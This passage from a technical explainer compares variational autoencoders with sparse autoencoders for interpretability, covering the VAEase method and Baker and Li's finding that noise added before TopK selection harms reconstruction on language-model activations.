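‖*x* − *Vμ*‖² + Σ *σⱼ*²‖*vⱼ*‖²

The second term is the error caused by noise. A latent with *σⱼ* = 1 adds the full squared length of its direction to this error, which can be avoided only by shrinking the direction to zero. But the decoder uses the same directions for every input, so this would also make the latent useless for the inputs it helps reconstruct.

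For example, suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the decoder assumes a noise variance of 0.01, so the loss includes the squared error divided by 0.02. If the feature is absent and its latent is pure noise with variance 1, the latent adds 1/0.02 = 50 nats to the loss. The encoder can instead output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, which adds 0.5 nats of error and 1.8 nats to the KL term. Even an absent feature therefore adds about 2.3 nats to the VAE's loss.

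For a rare feature, this can add more to the loss than encoding the feature removes. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 3 to one input in 1,000, perpendicular to everything else. Its variance is about 0.009, which is below the posterior collapse threshold set by the decoder's noise variance of 0.01, so its latent collapses. Yet leaving the feature out adds 9/0.02 = 450 nats to the reconstruction loss each time it occurs. A code that could switch the latent off without noise would need only about 4 nats for each input that contains the feature and none for the others.

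A nonlinear decoder could partly avoid this problem, because a few latents that are always active could indicate which of the others to use. This is one way to get the mixed latents that Clapham and colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues consider this scheme hard to learn, and point out that a decoder powerful enough to implement it may also be able to memorise a finite training set through a single latent, as the serial-number autoencoder does.

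### How VAEase silences unused latents

Lu and colleagues propose a small change, which they call VAEase. Before a latent reaches the decoder, they multiply it by one minus its standard deviation:

*z̃ⱼ* = (1 − *σⱼ*)*zⱼ*

An unneeded latent with *σⱼ* = 1 becomes exactly zero, whatever value the random draw had. A latent with *σⱼ* = 0.1 keeps 90% of its value, and the decoder can compensate for the rest with a slightly longer direction. The noise term in the error becomes

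Σ *σⱼ*²(1 − *σⱼ*)²‖*vⱼ*‖²

which is small when *σⱼ* is close to either 0 or 1. The decoder can therefore keep all its directions, and each input can use a different set of them. The change adds no weights to a standard VAE and requires no sparsity penalty to tune.

Giving the decoder the standard deviations as additional inputs would not work, because the encoder could encode the input in them without noise and the decoder could ignore the noisy latents. Multiplication is safer because it scales a latent's mean and noise by the same factor, so the latent does not become more precise relative to its size. However, VAEase is less suited to generating data, because its decoder needs standard deviations that the encoder computes from an input. Lu and colleagues present it as a method for sparse codes rather than for generation.

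VAEase can provably find the right number of active latents when the data lie on several separate low-dimensional surfaces. As the decoder's noise variance approaches zero, the best solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and almost every input on an *r*-dimensional surface has *r* active latents. This result requires the code to have at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the surfaces added together. A standard VAE tends to use that total number of latents for every input.

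The proof allows overcomplete codes. Suppose every input lies in a plane, on one of five lines from the origin through the corners of the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. A standard VAE with a linear decoder can use at most two latents. VAEase can use five, with only one active for each input, which gives a lower loss than keeping two active.

But the condition on width is hard to meet when inputs combine features freely. If each input has five out of 1,000 features, each of the 8.3 trillion combinations has its own five-dimensional subspace. The theorem would then require more than 41 trillion latents, although a dictionary with 1,000 directions could describe all the data. VAEase might still learn such a dictionary, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also covers only how many latents are active, not whether any of them has a meaning.

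They also show that if the decoder's directions are known and perpendicular, the VAEase loss for one input has a single minimum, while the loss of a comparable SAE can have 2^*d* local minima. This could make VAEase easier to train, but the result does not cover the overlapping directions of an overcomplete dictionary.

### VAEase on subspaces and language-model activations

Lu and colleagues first tested VAEase on artificial data. One data set had 500,000 points from three flat, four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. Another had points from four curved surfaces in 100 dimensions. They trained every method on all the points in a data set, then measured the average number of latents active for new points from each subspace or surface. All the methods had negligible reconstruction error.

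| Method | Three subspaces | Four curved surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| True number of dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| Standard VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |

As expected, the standard VAE used 13 latents for each flat subspace, close to the total of 12 dimensions. VAEase used four or five.

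The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret. The TopK SAE could activate only four latents for each point in the flat subspaces, yet it scored up to 10 because different points in the same subspace activated different latents. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure to find a consistent set of latents. It is a failure for estimating dimensions, but an interpretability researcher might want different latents for different parts of a subspace if those parts have different meanings.

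The language model test used about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia model. Another data set consisted of embeddings of Yelp reviews, which are vectors of 768 numbers that summarise a text. The SAE penalties were tuned to give errors roughly similar to those of the variational models, and the average number of active latents was then compared. The error scales differ between the two data sets.

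| Method | Pythia: active latents | Pythia: error | Yelp: active latents | Yelp: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 38.2 | 46.2 | 61.9 | 0.224 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 58.2 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 0.230 |
| TopK SAE | 30.0 | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 |
| Standard VAE | 87.9 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 0.277 |
| VAEase | 22.5 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 0.187 |

VAEase had the fewest active latents and the lowest error on these data. Using fewer active latents usually increases error, so a different L1 penalty would probably not have closed the gap. The standard VAE did worst on both measures, which fits the explanation based on fixed sparsity.

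However, the codes for Pythia, Yelp and the artificial data all had fewer latents than input dimensions (300 for 512 in Pythia and 512 for 768 in Yelp), so no method could have an overcomplete dictionary. Lu and colleagues also said they did not test whether people could interpret the latents. They compared only the number of active latents, assuming that fewer are easier to explain. Feature hedging and absorption cast doubt on this assumption because both can reduce the number of active latents by mixing features.

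The count also depends on a cut-off, so it is not exactly L0. Lu and colleagues separated active from inactive latents at the point that best divided large values from small ones, using standard deviations for the variational models and the sizes of the latents for SAEs. In a check on images of clothing, VAEase's error remained stable as they removed unneeded latents, which suggests that the cut-off was reasonable there.

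The results for images are more mixed. On handwritten digits, VAEase used 16.2 active latents, while a TopK SAE used 16.0 and had a slightly higher error. On clothing, VAEase used 12.4, while TopK used 15.0 and had a slightly lower error. The set of active latents also varied very little for digits, differing by an average of 0.49 latents between images of different digits and 0.31 between images of the same digit. For clothing, the figures were 2.11 and 0.68. VAEase can adapt its code to each input, but its sparsity was almost fixed for digits.

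### A wide variational SAE without sampling

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) tested an overcomplete code. Baker and Li trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer language model, using TopK to keep the 256 largest latents. They hoped that noise would give more control over how specific the latents are. If two latents differ only slightly in meaning, noise could blur the distinction, so training might favour one general latent instead.

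They first examined variational SAEs with a fixed standard deviation of 1, the default in public implementations. These implementations add no noise when the standard deviation is fixed, so the code consists of the encoder's means. The KL formula then reduces to ½ Σ *μⱼ*², and the model is a TopK SAE with an added L2 penalty, which penalizes squared values.

Baker and Li confirmed this by comparing two separately written training programs. The results differed at first because of five details, including the initial length of the decoder's directions and how the programs adjusted their gradients. With all five matched, the difference in explained variance was 0.0003, which was not statistically significant. Each detail had a clearly measurable effect by itself, so such details could also distort other comparisons of SAE designs.

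An L2 penalty favours duplicate latents rather than general ones. Suppose a feature needs a total value of 4 along one direction. A single latent adds ½ × 16 = 8 to the penalty, while two latents with the same direction and a value of 2 each together add only 4. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. In the ordinary TopK SAE, three-quarters of the latents were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all were used equally. With the L2 penalty, almost none were so rarely active, but more even use does not mean that the latents represented more general features.

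### Noise before TopK

When Baker and Li turned on sampling and let the network learn the noise level, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329, the best result with any positive weight on the KL term. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop, and the noise itself caused the rest.

The noise was so harmful because the model added it before TopK chose the latents. Suppose TopK keeps two of four latents, whose means are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Without noise, it keeps the first two. If the noise draws are −0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the noisy values are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so TopK keeps the first and the fourth. The code then loses the second latent, whose feature was present, and includes the fourth, whose value is entirely noise.

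Even a little noise can change which latents are selected. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the smallest latent kept and the largest one dropped typically differed by only 0.0001. The noise in Baker and Li's model had a minimum standard deviation of about 0.05, 500 times that difference. In one trained model, 71% of the selected latents were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero. Two passes over the same token shared roughly 50 of their 256 latents, while two random selections would share 32 on average.

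Greater width should make this worse. If all 2,048 latents had a mean of zero and equal noise, the 256 largest in magnitude would be those more than about 1.5 standard deviations from zero. With 131,072 latents, the cut-off would rise to about 3.1 standard deviations, because more draws would produce more large values. A latent for a feature that is present would therefore need a larger mean to stand out from the noise. Baker and Li tested only one width, so this prediction is untested.

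They also varied the initial noise level and repeated the experiment with JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold. The overlap below is again the number of latents selected in both passes divided by the number selected in either pass.

| Initial noise | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
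| None | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 0.771 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |

TopK's reconstructions improved steadily as its selection of latents became more stable. JumpReLU's selection was more stable, but at high noise levels it missed its target of 256 active latents. When it stayed near the target, less noise still improved reconstruction, although the overlap hardly changed. Noise therefore harms reconstruction both by making the selection unstable and by making the values of the chosen latents less accurate.

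The network could reduce its noise during training, so the strong effect of the starting noise level is surprising. It suggests that training did not reach the better, lower-noise solutions, at least within 10,000 steps. At 1,024 activations per step, the network trained on about 10 million activations, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used.

### Why the two results are compatible

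VAEase outperformed SAEs in its tests, while Baker and Li's variational SAE was much worse than an ordinary SAE. The two models use noise differently. In VAEase, the encoder computes each latent's standard deviation from the input, and this alone determines how much the latent is silenced, so the same input silences the same latents regardless of the noise. In Baker and Li's model, the noise also affects which latents are active.

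VAEase can also make the noise in its active latents very small. It learns the decoder's noise variance. As reconstruction improves, this variance falls, and any noise left in the latents adds more to the loss. Baker and Li instead gave the reconstruction error a constant weight and did not let the standard deviation fall below about 0.05. They mention VAEase but did not test it, so their results are evidence only against adding noise before TopK or JumpReLU.

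Their evidence comes from one layer of one small model, with one width and one sparsity target. The codes had 256 active latents for 512 dimensions, which is much less sparse than most SAE codes. They compared one variational SAE without sampling to a TopK SAE on two concept-removal tests. The variational SAE did better on one test and worse on the other. Chanin's audit found both tests unreliable, so this comparison does not settle which dictionary is more useful.

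A direct test would be to train VAEase with several times as many latents as input dimensions, then compare its latents with an SAE's for readability and for their effects on the language model. Another option would be to apply TopK to the latents' means and add noise only to the selected latents, which would keep the selection stable. Baker and Li suggest building the randomness into the selection, so that training can account for it, or using a spike-and-slab prior. Tonolini and colleagues had already shown that such a prior can work on small images, with a much narrower code than an interpretability SAE's.
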